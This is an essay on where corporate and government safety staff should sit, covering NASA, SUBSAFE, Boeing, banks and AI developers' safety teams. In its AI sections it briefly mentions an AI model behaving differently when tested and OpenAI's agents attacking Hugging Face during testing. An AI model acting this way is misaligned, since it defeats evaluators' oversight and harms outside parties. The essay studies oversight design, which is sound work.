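In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the wing. Foam had struck shuttles throughout the programme's 22 years of flights, and managers had come to see this as a maintenance problem, a change in attitude that is an example of the normalisation of deviance. A team of engineers asked for pictures of the wing in orbit to assess the damage. Managers refused because nobody had shown that the damage was dangerous, but the engineers needed the pictures to show that. Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth on 1 February, killing all seven people on board.

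The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA had "inverted" the burden of proof, so that engineers had to show the shuttle was unsafe. Safety staff attended both the engineers' and the managers' meetings during the flight but said very little at either. The engineers' findings also got shorter as they moved up the hierarchy. Their briefing took 40 minutes even after they cut it to fit the schedule, but it became a three-minute item at the meeting where senior managers discussed the foam strike.

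The board blamed the safety staff's silence on their lack of capability and resources independent of the shuttle programme. That is reasonable, but funding can't be the whole explanation, because ordinary engineers kept quiet too. Some wrote worried emails to one another about the foam but never sent them to the senior managers, who were far above them in rank. Giving the safety office its own budget would not have changed that hierarchy.

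NASA's shuttle programme managed the shuttle's costs and schedule, and also decided when to waive its technical requirements. NASA kept a list of 4,222 components whose failure could destroy the shuttle and kill its crew, and it had granted waivers for 3,233 of them. More than a third of those waivers had not been reviewed in the previous ten years.

### A separate owner for the rules

The board recommended that NASA create an independent technical authority. It would set the shuttle's technical standards, decide what counted as an anomaly and verify for itself that each shuttle was ready to launch. It alone could grant waivers. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for costs or schedules. Warwick, reporting for FlightGlobal, quotes a board member, Stephen Turcotte, on the principle: "The programme should not be deciding its own margins."

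The board also wanted the headquarters safety office to have its own budget and direct authority over the shuttle's safety staff, as the Rogers Commission had intended. But a safety office that can only object still has to persuade managers before every launch. The technical authority went further because it would own the requirements, and a shuttle that didn't meet them would stay on the ground unless the authority granted a waiver.

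A year before the accident, a task force supported by the RAND Corporation had proposed another way to give safety staff this kind of power. Each launch would need three "keys", held by NASA, its main contractor and an independent safety function. The board thought the scheme imperfect but agreed that an independent function should be able to stop preparations for a flight.

A group that reviewed NASA's changes before the shuttle flew again concluded, in findings published by SpaceRef, that the agency had met the intent of the board's management recommendations, partly by establishing an Independent Technical Authority. The shuttle then flew 22 more times before it retired in 2011, and every crew returned safely. That is only weak evidence that the reforms worked, because NASA had lost two shuttles in its first 113 flights, and at that rate it would have had about a two-in-three chance of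 completing another 22 safely. A large piece of foam also came off the tank on the first of the 22 flights, though it missed the shuttle.

### How the Navy certifies a submarine

The board had borrowed much of its advice from the US Navy. On 10 April 1963 the nuclear submarine Thresher sank during a deep test dive with 129 people on board. In *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, Sullivan (2003) told Congress that nobody knows the exact cause, but the Navy thinks a pipe joint failed and flooded the engine room. Thresher had about 3,000 joints of the suspect kind. During its last stay in the shipyard, inspectors tested 145 of them, on the condition that the tests didn't delay the vessel. Fourteen per cent of those were substandard. At that rate, the submarine may have gone to sea with more than 400 bad joints.

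Within two months the Navy had created the SUBSAFE programme. Its only purpose is to give reasonable assurance that a submarine will keep water out and can surface if water gets in. Other programmes deal with fire, weapons and the reactor.

SUBSAFE divides responsibility among three organisations. Programme managers build and maintain the submarines and manage costs and schedules. A technical authority sets the safety requirements, and only its experts can approve exceptions to them. The safety and quality assurance office audits everyone's work. When a submarine is ready, its programme manager presents the evidence to a senior official, with the other two organisations present. Any of the three can stop the process until its concern is resolved.

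The burden of proof is on the people who want the submarine to sail. They need what the Navy calls objective quality evidence, such as signed records of each weld and test. Sullivan told Congress that without these records there is no basis for certification, however well someone did the work.

The table compares this with the shuttle programme as the Columbia board found it.

| | Space shuttle, 2003 | SUBSAFE |
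|---|---|---|
| Who can waive a safety requirement | The programme that manages costs and schedule | A technical authority outside the programme |
| How common exceptions are | Waivers for about three-quarters of the most critical components | Exceptions to normal practice |
| Who controls the money for safety work | Largely the shuttle programme | Not the programme manager |
| Who can stop approval | Headquarters safety staff signed the flight certificate, but lacked the means to do detailed analysis of their own | The programme manager, the technical authority or the safety office |

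The Navy's safety staff are less separate than the table suggests. The official who certifies a new submarine is in charge of the Navy's submarine programmes, so he must also consider the schedule. The official who certifies a submarine after a major overhaul runs the directorate that contains the safety office. But that official has to verify that everyone agrees before he signs, so a safety office that can refuse its agreement is hard to ignore, regardless of who appraises its staff.

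### What the loss record can show

Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines for reasons other than combat, an average of one every three years. By the time Sullivan testified 40 years later, it had lost one more, the Scorpion, in 1968. The Navy had not certified Scorpion under SUBSAFE, and Sullivan said the evidence indicated that the programme would not have saved it. NAVSEA, the command that runs SUBSAFE, later reported that the Navy had still never lost a certified submarine.

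The comparison slightly overstates SUBSAFE's effect, because submarines were already becoming safer. Thirteen of the 16 losses happened before the end of 1944, and many of the boats lost were small, early ones. From 1945 to 1963 the Navy lost three, or about one every six years. At that rate it could have expected to lose about six more by 2003, and the chance of losing one or none would have been little more than 1 per cent.

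Even this comparison is slightly unfair to the earlier period, because the Navy started the programme in response to the loss of Thresher, so the "before" years were bound to end with a loss. Excluding Thresher, the chance of one or no losses in the following 40 years rises to about 6 per cent. Safety probably did improve, and SUBSAFE is a good candidate for the cause, but the Navy was also changing its submarines and crew training, and the record isn't enough to separate these causes. It also isn't enough to separate the effect of the reporting lines from that of the rest of SUBSAFE, which includes strict paperwork and regular audits.

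The programme also began to slip. A Navy review of SUBSAFE in the mid-1980s found complacency after years of success. In Sullivan's words, "standards were beginning to be seen as goals vice [instead of] hard requirements". In 1985, partway through the review, the Navy made the safety office an independent organisation, and the office's own audits then helped to expose the problems. The loss of Challenger a few months later made the work more urgent. The separation of powers, which dated in part from 1963, had not kept standards from slipping, but it may have helped the Navy notice before it lost another submarine.

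The Navy seems to have learned more from Challenger than NASA did. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board noted that the naval reactors programme had taught more than 5,000 people about the accident since 1996, while NASA had not used its own accidents to train new engineers. In annual training, SUBSAFE staff hear a recording of a submarine's hull collapsing.

### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

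Boeing's 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS reacted to a faulty sensor by repeatedly pushing the aircraft's nose down. Barkett and colleagues recount that Boeing modified its old 737 to compete with Airbus because this was faster and cheaper than designing a new aircraft. Boeing wanted the regulator to treat the MAX as a variant of the 737 so that airlines wouldn't have to pay to retrain pilots in simulators. During development, engineers gave MCAS more power over the aircraft and let it rely on a single sensor.

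The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had to certify the design, but it delegated much of the work to Boeing employees called authorised representatives. AirInsight describes their job as validating, on the FAA's behalf, that Boeing's systems and designs complied with FAA requirements. Under an older arrangement, the FAA chose engineers at Boeing for this work, and they reported their findings directly to its staff. Boeing paid their salaries under both arrangements, but from 2009 it also chose them, and they reported to Boeing managers instead of directly to the FAA.

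When the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) investigated the effects of this arrangement, it listed production pressure on Boeing's employees and the representatives' conflicts of interest among its main concerns. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016 that the committee obtained, 39 per cent of the representatives who replied said they perceived undue pressure, and 29 per cent were worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey can't show how often pressure changed a decision, but it is unusually good evidence because Boeing conducted it before either crash, so hindsight could not have affected the answers.

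The committee also found that some representatives did not pass on important information. According to Business Jet Traveler, one raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016 but did not relay them to the FAA, and Boeing made no adequate change to the design. In an earlier simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, although federal guidelines assume pilots respond within four. Boeing had no legal duty to share that result with the FAA. Kroll and colleagues add that Boeing cited the success of a similar system on a military tanker as sufficient evidence, even though the MAX version differed in important ways.

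Some of the failures happened inside the FAA, where nobody answered to Boeing. Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020) quotes the committee's finding that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing". Those managers had come to trust Boeing. The inquiry therefore doesn't show that FAA staff would have prevented the crashes by doing all the certification work themselves.

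The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote its final report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). A panel of experts set up by the transportation secretary was less critical and defended delegation as part of a system that had generally worked. The panel had some reason to, since US passenger airlines had flown for almost a decade before the MAX crashes without an accident that killed more than one person. Without delegation, the FAA would also need many more engineers with knowledge found mostly at manufacturers.

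### What changed at Boeing

In September 2019 Boeing announced that engineers throughout the company would report to its chief engineer instead of to the managers of each business. Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Boeing still employs the people who certify its designs, but the FAA now has to approve each of these employees. The Act made it illegal for Boeing's supervisors to interfere with their work and protected their right to speak to the FAA directly.

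The Act also required an outside panel to examine the results. In February 2024 the panel reported that Boeing had reorganised the management of these employees, which left fewer opportunities for interference and retaliation. But it found that managers could still retaliate through decisions about pay and furloughs. A reorganisation can change reporting lines and still leave the old managers in control of the money, a weakness that auditors also found at NASA in 1990.

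A month before the panel reported, a piece of the fuselage blew out of a 737 MAX during an Alaska Airlines flight because workers at Boeing's factory had not put back the bolts that held it in place. Nobody died. The fault was in how Boeing built the aircraft, so the accident is poor evidence about whether the new arrangements for certifying designs were working. But it showed that independent engineers in one part of a company may offer no protection against hurried work in another.

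### Agencies that promoted the industries they policed

A whole agency can be in the position of an embedded team. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Congress split it in 1974, giving safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and research to a separate agency. In 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Barkett and colleagues report that a presidential commission blamed deficiencies in how both the industry and the new regulator approached safety. Many of the regulator's staff and habits had come from the Atomic Energy Commission, so the split may not have had time to have much effect.

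The Minerals Management Service leased areas of seabed to oil companies, collected royalties from them and enforced the safety rules they had to follow. An agency in that position brings in less money if it holds up drilling. After an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 workers and caused a vast oil spill in April 2010, the Interior Department split the service into separate offices for revenue, leasing and safety. Disasters of that size are so rare that we can't tell from the years since whether the split has made another one less likely.

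Both splits removed an open conflict between two missions, but an industry could still put pressure on its regulator through Congress or by hiring the regulator's staff. The splits are therefore better evidence that governments came to distrust the old structure than that the new one worked.

### Risk officers in banks

Banking, unlike spaceflight and aviation, has a fairly large number of similar organisations that all faced the same crisis. Many banks have a chief risk officer, whose staff try to limit the losses that traders and lenders could cause. In some banks this officer reports to the chief executive, who is also responsible for profits, and in others to the board.

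Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli studied more than 70 large US bank groups in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013). They built an index of how strong and independent each bank's risk function was. A bank scored higher if its risk officer was a senior executive with a salary close to the chief executive's, and if the board's risk committee met often and included someone with banking experience. Banks with higher scores before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans during it and lower "tail risk", meaning their shares fell less on their worst days. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year went with lower tail risk and higher profits in the next.

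Much of the index measures the risk officer's status, and a well-paid officer may still report to the chief executive, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the reporting line. Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid came closer in *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis* (2012). They found that US banks whose risk officer reported directly to the board had significantly better share returns and return on equity in 2007 and 2008 than banks whose officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. More familiar governance measures, such as board independence, were mostly unrelated to performance or associated with worse performance.

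These findings fit the argument for independent teams, but cautious banks may simply be more likely to appoint risk officers who report to the board. Suppose that reporting lines have no effect, and that in a crisis 50 cautious banks each lose 30 per cent of their value and 50 bold banks each lose 50 per cent. If 40 of the cautious banks and 10 of the bold ones have a risk officer who reports to the board, banks with such an officer lose 34 per cent on average and the others lose 46 per cent. A researcher who couldn't see which banks were cautious might credit the reporting line with saving 12 per cent of a bank's value.

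Selection can also work in the opposite direction. A bank that plans to take large risks has more reason to hire a powerful risk officer, which would make independent officers look less effective than they are. Ellul and Yerramilli considered both possibilities and compared each bank with itself over time as well as with other banks. This accounts for differences between banks that don't change, such as a long tradition of caution. It doesn't isolate the risk department's effect if a new chief executive decides to take fewer risks and strengthens the department in the same year.

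Another limit of the banking studies is that they measure harm to the bank and its shareholders. A risk officer who prevents that harm is doing what the chief executive should want anyway, at least in the long run. The studies therefore can't show whether an independent officer would also protect outsiders.

### Inquiries into failures

Accident inquiries and the case studies of drift both start from failures. But NASA's safety staff also depended on the shuttle programme during the 111 flights up to 2003 that didn't end in disaster.

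The Columbia Accident Investigation Board tried to correct for this by examining three organisations that had largely avoided accidents: SUBSAFE, the Navy's reactor programme and the Aerospace Corporation, which independently checks rockets for the US Air Force. But the board chose them for those records. If it had looked for independent safety offices first and checked their records afterwards, it might have found some that had failed.

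The board gave failure rates for one of its comparisons: 2.9 per cent for launches that the Aerospace Corporation had checked and 14.6 per cent for commercial launches. It attributed the difference to independent checking. But the figures came from a briefing at a launch safety forum whose listed host was the Aerospace Corporation. The Air Force may also have used more proven rockets or spent more on each launch.

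Better evidence would come from organisations that could not choose their reporting lines. Since 2015 the Federal Reserve has required large US bank groups to have a chief risk officer who reports to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee. Researchers could compare banks just above the rule's size threshold with banks just below it, after checking that none had stayed small to avoid the rule. They would also have to record whether anyone held the post. Silicon Valley Bank, whose risk department had changed its model's assumptions after an unwelcome result, had no chief risk officer for about eight months of 2022.

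## Should safety staff work inside the teams that ship products?

The failures at NASA and Boeing are a strong argument for separating safety staff from the managers whose work they check. But safety staff at technology companies often complain that product teams involve them late, don't tell them release dates and sometimes deny them access to the version customers will use. Separating safety staff from product teams would make them freer to object, but it could worsen these problems, and they might know too little about the product to recognise which problems to raise.

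### The case for embedding

Suppose the invented company puts its evaluator in the product team a year before launch. She attends the meeting where engineers choose the training data and notices that it includes a lot of working attack code. Removing the code that week takes a few hours. If she had found the problem in the finished model, the company would have had to retrain it or add a filter. When a change takes so little work, an evaluator rarely needs authority to get it made.

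Engineers also tell colleagues things they wouldn't put in a formal report. An engineer who half suspects that the model behaves differently during tests knows he might be wrong, so he is more likely to mention it to a safety colleague who helped him fix a bug last month than to an office that could stop the launch.

Embedded staff can also help engineers turn a general principle into a change in the product. According to Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*, people at Microsoft would read the principles from the company's central Office of Responsible AI and not know how they applied. A former member of Microsoft's ethics and society team said the team's job was to show them how, and to write rules where none existed. The team also designed a role-playing game, Judgment Call, to help designers imagine the harm a product might do while they could still change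 the product.

A broader argument for embedding is that engineers may stop thinking about safety once a separate department is responsible for it. *Implementing Externally Induced Innovations* (Marcus, 1988) offers some support for giving the people who run a system a say in how to keep it safe. After the Three Mile Island accident, the US nuclear regulator introduced new safety reviews at power plants. Plants with relatively poor safety records tended to follow the rules rigidly and continued to perform poorly, while those with stronger records tended to keep their autonomy and continued to perform well.

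This suggests that a review imposed from outside can become mere paperwork at the places that most need it. But it doesn't show that autonomy makes a plant safer, because good management may explain both the strong record and the confidence to adapt the rules. A regulator would be unwise to give a badly run plant more freedom based on this finding.

### The case for independence

An embedded evaluator whose bonus depends on the head of product takes a personal risk when she recommends a delay. She may also like her colleagues and not want to spoil a year of their work. If she reports to someone outside the deployment organisation, she can recommend a delay and still expect a fair appraisal. *Advocates* presents an economic model in which someone who also has to argue for launching has little reason to keep looking for dangers.

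Independence can also protect a safety evaluator's time. Two weeks before a launch, the head of product needs everyone who can read code, so an embedded evaluator may end up fixing ordinary bugs. Looking for faint signs of danger is easy to postpone because most of them turn out to be nothing. *How to design a safety organization* (Woods, 2012) describes research in which skilled weather forecasters made time for a similar search. They came to work looking for the unsettled part of the day's weather and followed up small discrepancies even when they were busy, while less skilled forecasters only reacted to whatever demanded their attention.

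A separate team can also see risks that no single product team is responsible for. Suppose five teams each release an AI agent, and each accepts a 2 per cent chance of a serious incident in the first year. If the risks are unrelated, the company has a nearly 10 per cent chance of at least one serious incident, which its chief executive might never have accepted. The agents may also be dangerous in combination, for example if one can read a customer's email and another can make payments.

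People who work with a fault for years also get used to it. Vaughan, comparing the two shuttle accidents, recalls a press conference a few days after the loss of Columbia. The shuttle programme's manager, Ron Dittemore, held up a piece of foam about the size of the one that had hit the wing and discounted it as a probable cause. "We were comfortable with it," he said. An outsider might have asked why, but outsiders ask many questions that have good answers, and engineers who must answer them all will eventually resent the interruptions.

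### Depending on the organisation you watch

In 1990 Vaughan argued that autonomy and interdependence kept the bodies overseeing shuttle safety from preventing the Challenger disaster. Autonomy meant that NASA and its contractors were separate organisations from some of their overseers, who therefore couldn't see much of their work. Interdependence meant that the overseers and the people they watched needed things from each other, such as money, information or a successful programme.

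The main difficulty for the outside panel of advisers that Congress set up in 1967 was staying independent of NASA. Its members could not follow everything that thousands of engineers did at NASA and its contractors, so they relied heavily on NASA to tell them where to look. NASA's own safety staff were closer to the work, but they depended on the agency for their budgets, careers and even continued existence. NASA let a separate panel on crew safety lapse in the early 1980s, as it came to treat shuttle flights as routine.

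Interdependence also made firm enforcement less likely. Congress had paid for the shuttle and wanted it to succeed, so it had little reason to back its advisers in a dispute that might ground the programme. Parties that depend on each other usually prefer to negotiate.

Vaughan's study shows that an overseer can depend on the organisation it oversees for information, resources or both, though the study covers only one agency and she wrote it knowing the outcome. When a company moves a safety team out of the deployment organisation, the team may depend less on that organisation for resources but more for information. Moving the team back in may do the reverse. To reduce both kinds of dependence, the company would have to guarantee an outside team access to the product, or guarantee an inside team its own funding.

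### Four demands at once

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board expected to find a vigorous safety organisation at NASA 17 years after Challenger, but didn't. When Congress reviewed NASA's plans for reform, its staff asked Woods how to design a safety organisation that would work. He answered that it has to be independent, involved, informed and informative.

An independent safety organisation can challenge senior managers' beliefs about risk. Woods thought this independence required separate funding, and leaders chosen and held accountable outside the normal chain of command. To be involved, the organisation has to take part in everyday decisions, for example by owning technical standards, granting waivers and judging whether a system is ready. To be informed, it has to find out how people actually do their work, which may differ from what managers imagine. To be informative, it has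 to use that knowledge to change managers' view of the risks and direct money towards the weak points.

Woods acknowledged that these demands conflict. A safety engineer who attends every design meeting will learn a lot, but she may start to share the assumptions she should be questioning, or end up judging a decision she helped to make. If she stays away to protect her independence, her colleagues will stop telling her things, and she may spend her time counting whatever she can still see. Woods warned that even a safety organisation with a voice at the top can be quite disconnected from the work. If she brings managers too much unwelcome news, they may also stop inviting her to the meetings where they make decisions.

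Woods called another difficulty the problem of "cold water and an empty gun". Safety staff pour cold water when they raise a question that stops work. Their gun is empty if they can't then tell engineers how to fix the problem and still meet the deadline, so managers learn to go around them. He wanted safety staff to control enough money to pay for solutions. In the invented company, the risk team could then hire two engineers to fix the model's weakness to split-up requests, instead of only writing a report.

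Leaders may not agree to this for long. Woods recognised that he was asking them to fund a group whose job was to question their decisions, and that safety spending matters most when an organisation can least afford it. Leaders may accept this just after an accident, but they usually give in to production pressure as the memory fades.

Woods compared safety to a fishery, which each boat has a reason to overuse even though all of them depend on it. The political economist Elinor Ostrom found that communities often protect such resources through several overlapping authorities, and that a single authority giving orders tends not to work well. By analogy, safety staff might do best as one of several centres of power in a company, rather than as its police. The comparison fits AI less well, because fishermen suffer when the fish run out, while a developer's managers may lose little if their model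 harms people who aren't customers. Woods's four requirements are well reasoned, but they don't come from comparing organisations that met them with organisations that didn't.

### Microsoft's evolving team

Microsoft argued for embedding safety staff in product teams when it began to break up its ethics and society team. Platformer reports that the team had about 30 engineers, designers and philosophers at its largest, in 2020. A reorganisation in October 2022 cut it to about seven. In a recording of the meeting that followed, John Montgomery, corporate vice president of AI, told staff that the chief executive and chief technology officer were pressing very hard to get OpenAI's latest models to customers "at a very high speed".

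One employee asked him to reconsider, and he declined because the pressure hadn't changed. But he said the team was "evolving" and that more of its energy would go into the individual product teams. About five months later, in March 2023, Microsoft eliminated what was left of the team during a round of 10,000 layoffs.

If Microsoft had moved these people into product teams with the same job and enough time to do it, its products might have become safer. Most of them transferred to other parts of the company, but that doesn't show they kept the same job. Microsoft said it had increased the number of people accountable for its AI principles, both in product teams and in the Office of Responsible AI, which it kept after the cut. That number could include engineers who had many other duties.

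The recording is unusually direct evidence of displacement, because the manager who shrank the team gave speed as his reason and didn't claim to have found a better way to prevent harm. A lot of money was also at stake, since Microsoft had told investors that each percentage point of the search market it took from Google would be worth $2 billion a year. The cut is weaker evidence about Microsoft's safety work as a whole, because three other groups in the company still worked on responsible AI.

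The team had already found that access to a product didn't give it power over that product. In 2022 it warned in a memo that Bing Image Creator, which was based on an OpenAI model, could closely imitate an artist's work if a user typed little more than the artist's name. The memo described this as a threat to Microsoft's brand, the kind of business argument that ethics staff elsewhere have found effective. The team suggested blocking the names of living artists and setting up a marketplace for their work. Employees said that Microsoft did neither before it launched the tool in a few countries. Microsoft said it had modified the tool to address the memo's concerns. Both accounts may be true, in which case the team influenced the product but someone else decided which risks to accept.

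A separate safety body doesn't necessarily have more control. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review major models before release. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times that Microsoft had tested a version of GPT-4 in India in late 2022 without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied this, then acknowledged that it had run small tests with an early version of the model that the board had not reviewed.

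The board stood outside any single product team, but people could apparently start a test without its signature. Under the Navy's SUBSAFE programme, by contrast, a submarine can't get its certificate until the safety office agrees. An AI developer could similarly set its servers to run only model versions with a recorded approval. Microsoft might reasonably argue that small trials are a good way to find problems. In that case the rules should exempt small trials openly, so that the board knows which ones it won't see.

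### Meta after the election

Facebook (now Meta) had a civic integrity team that tried to limit the harm the company's services did to elections and public life. In December 2020, a month after the US presidential election, the company dispersed the team among other groups. It said that joining a larger integrity organisation would let the team's methods help with other problems. Frances Haugen, a former product manager on the team who later leaked company documents, thought Facebook's leaders had decided that the danger was over. On 6 January 2021, a crowd that rejected the election result attacked the US Capitol.

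BuzzFeed News later published an internal Facebook report on how the company had handled "Stop the Steal", the movement behind many of the false claims about the election. Staff had judged its groups and pages one at a time and removed each only after it had broken enough rules, so they did not treat the movement as a whole until it was too late. An independent team with a view across the company might have noticed the pattern. But the movement began to grow in November, when the civic integrity team still existed, so the attack doesn't prove that dispersing the team caused the failure.

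The timing of the decision is more informative. An election that passes without a disaster may mean that the danger was small or that the team did its job. Managers who can't tell which will be tempted to break up a successful safety team as soon as the event that justified it is over.

In November 2023 The Information reported that Meta had also broken up its Responsible AI team, which looked for problems such as bias in the company's AI systems. Most of its members joined the group that built generative AI products, and others moved to AI infrastructure. Meta said the former members would continue to support responsible AI work across the company.

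This was a fairly pure case of embedding, but the staff may not have had much independence to lose. Business Insider had reported that earlier cuts had weakened the team, and that it had to negotiate at length with other groups before putting its ideas into practice. After the move, its members could learn about new products earlier, but most of them worked for managers who had to launch those products. To judge the result, we would need to know what they found and changed before and after the move.

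### Google moves staff in both directions

Google has placed this work in several parts of the company. In January 2024, *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* reported that Google was restructuring its Responsible Innovation team, which checked internal projects against the company's AI principles. The team belonged to global affairs, the division that also handles lobbying and public policy. It had just lost its leader, though a spokesperson said its work would continue in a stronger form. Later that year, Google's *Building for our AI future* announced that the responsible AI teams in its research division would join Google DeepMind, its main AI laboratory, "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled".

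In 2026 Google moved staff the other way. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported in late August that a responsibility team of about 90 people would move from DeepMind to global affairs in early September. The team tests whether Google's models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and studies how chatbots affect their users psychologically. The e-commerce newsletter Shopifreaks, summarising a Wall Street Journal report in *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026), wrote that staff told managers the move would weaken their independence and narrow their view of what the Gemini teams were building. Some asked to move to research groups.

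The fears of losing access and losing independence are both understandable. Although the team was leaving the organisation that builds the models, its new division has interests of its own. A lobbyist who is telling legislators that Google's safeguards are adequate won't welcome a colleague's finding that the latest model gives useful advice on nerve agents. He may not care whether the model launches in March or April, but he may want softer wording in the published report, or no report until after a vote. The team would then face pressure over what it could say instead of when it had to finish. A safety team becomes more independent only if its new managers have less reason than the old ones to want a particular answer.

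Google could reasonably defend the move. Ahlawat and colleagues found that legal requirements were the strongest argument ethics staff had, and a division that deals with governments may know which failures regulators will punish. DeepMind was also under pressure, and if the team had stayed there, it would have worked for Koray Kavukcuoglu, who was taking over the laboratory that August. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) quotes him as saying the laboratory had to work with "absolute intention and velocity". He made the plans for Gemini his primary focus, although he also said that DeepMind's mission to build AI responsibly would not change.

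The evidence is mostly staff fears from before the move, and the accounts trace back to one newspaper. Those fears deserve some weight because the staff know which files and meetings they rely on. A better test is whether the team still receives new Gemini models as early as it used to, and whether its findings reach release approvers without a policy manager editing them first.

OpenAI had done the opposite in July, when it put its safety teams under a research leader and promised them earlier influence over launches. If two leading developers can make opposite moves in the same summer and describe similar work before and after, outsiders probably can't tell much about how safe their models will be just from where safety staff work.

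### Powers that matter more than location

To prevent harm, a safety team has to learn about a problem, report it honestly and get somebody to act. Suppose an embedded team learns of 90 per cent of a product's serious problems but reports only half of those, because its members worry about their jobs. Suppose also that an independent team learns of half the problems and reports 90 per cent of those. If managers act on one report in five, the company fixes 9 per cent of the serious problems in both cases.

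| Arrangement | Problems the team learns of | Share of those it reports | Reports that lead to a fix | Problems fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded | 90% | 50% | 20% | 9% |
| Independent | 50% | 90% | 20% | 9% |
| Mixed | 80% | 80% | 20% | 13% |
| Independent, with stop authority | 50% | 90% | 60% | 27% |

These numbers are invented, and location would matter more if an independent team learned of only a tenth of the problems. But because the results of the three steps are multiplied together, a very good result on one can't make up for a very bad result on another. At Microsoft, the ethics team knew about the image generator's fault and reported it before launch, so giving the team better access would not have solved the main problem.

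The most important power over a single launch is the authority to stop it. Over several years, control of the safety team's budget and appraisals may matter just as much, because a manager who can't overrule the team can still shrink it. The team also needs a right to see models, designs and test results, even when it is unpopular with the product team. Who can grant exceptions to the team's checks matters too.

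Some mixed designs try to give these powers to safety staff who still work inside product teams. For example, a central safety office can hire, pay and promote the safety engineers who sit with each team. This works less well if product managers can still influence the engineers' pay, as they could at Boeing after its reorganisation. Engineers who spend every day with a team will also probably want its approval, even if someone outside the team appraises them.

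Another option is to separate advice from approval. Embedded staff help engineers design a safer model, and a second group that took no part in the design decides whether it is ready. Nobody then has to judge their own work, and the embedded staff can tell the second group what to look for. But they may be reluctant to disclose their own mistakes.

Companies can also rotate evaluators through product teams for a year at a time, so that they return to the central office with recent knowledge of how those teams work. An evaluator may be less frank, though, if she expects to work for the same head of product again.

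All of these designs cost more than a single team because some of the work overlaps. Woods thought this overlap was necessary, but warned that it can look inefficient when an organisation is under severe pressure to cut costs. Before October 2022, Microsoft had a central office that wrote the rules and a sizeable team that helped designers apply them. Its leaders cut the team when they wanted to move faster, but kept the central office.

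## Which arrangements slow or prevent displacement?

Microsoft's leaders could shrink their ethics team because nothing obliged them to keep it. Companies, legislators and researchers have proposed many arrangements that would make such a decision harder. Some give safety staff powers that managers responsible for a launch can't take away during a dispute, while others let outsiders see what happens inside a company or punish the company. Few have had a clear test at an AI developer, so the case for them depends heavily on evidence from other industries.

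### Stopping a launch

Suppose the invented company's risk team can refuse to sign a release, and the head of product can't overrule it. She has a reason to consult the team months in advance, because a late objection would make her miss the launch date. A team with this power may therefore change how engineers build a product even if it rarely blocks one. Barkett and colleagues recommend giving safety staff the power to stop a release and having them report to managers who aren't responsible for launch dates. They haven't tested the proposal, though the Navy's submarine safety office has long had a similar power.

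Companies can avoid a power to block releases by calling a launch a preview or a small trial. Microsoft, for example, tested GPT-4 in India without the approval of the board it shared with OpenAI. The power also comes too late for some dangers that arise before release, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during testing. Whoever holds the power may also hesitate to use it, because colleagues will see the lost revenue but not the accident that blocking the release prevented.

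Stop authority works better if the people who want to launch bear the burden of proof. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: research in sealed-off environments, use by the company's own employees, and release to outsiders. A model needs a safety review to move to the next stage. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. If reviewers apply these rules strictly, missing evidence will hold a model back.

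The rules also have to settle how much evidence is enough. Suppose the invented company adds its filter, and the evaluator tries 50 reworded requests without getting any useful help. A model that helped with 6 per cent of such requests would pass this test about one time in 20. To rule out a rate above 1 per cent with the same confidence, the evaluator would need about 300 clean attempts. If the company sets no standard in advance, the head of product can stop the test after 50 attempts and say that the burden of proof has been met.

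Another weakness is that a company may choose which decisions its overseers see. OpenAI writes that its conclusions "may be reviewed" with an internal Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a board committee, but this wording doesn't commit it to sending either body every difficult case.

### Answering objections in writing

Barkett and colleagues also want companies to record safety objections, answer them in writing and pass them upwards without relying on the managers under pressure to launch. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has had a similar procedure for decades. An employee who disagrees with a decision can file a "differing professional opinion". A small panel, including one member from a list the employee proposes, examines it, and a senior manager must give a written decision.

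Requiring a written answer to objections might have helped OpenAI in April 2025, when expert testers felt that an updated model was slightly off but users liked it. Whoever wrote the answer would have had to explain why good user ratings resolved the testers' concern, and might have noticed that the ratings did not resolve it. The procedure also counteracts structural secrecy, because the chief executive can read an objection in the objector's own words instead of a green mark on a slide.

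Managers can defeat the procedure by giving every objection the same polite reply. A company could check for this by counting how many objections changed a decision. If none did in one year, the objections might have been weak, but five years without a change would suggest that nobody was really considering them.

Barkett and colleagues suggest a "pre-mortem" for employees who have doubts they can't yet defend in writing. In this exercise, held before launch, staff imagine that the product has caused a disaster and describe the decisions that could have led to it. People can then raise a worry without accusing a colleague.

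### Money, chips and pay

A safety team with a protected budget receives a fixed amount that product managers can't reassign. For an AI developer, the budget has to cover computing power as well as money, and specify what happens as the company buys more chips. OpenAI's 2023 promise to support superalignment research did neither clearly. A company could still weaken a protected budget by giving the team its oldest hardware or by counting ordinary product work as safety research. Publishing how much computing power each safety project used, and on what kind of chip, would make this harder.

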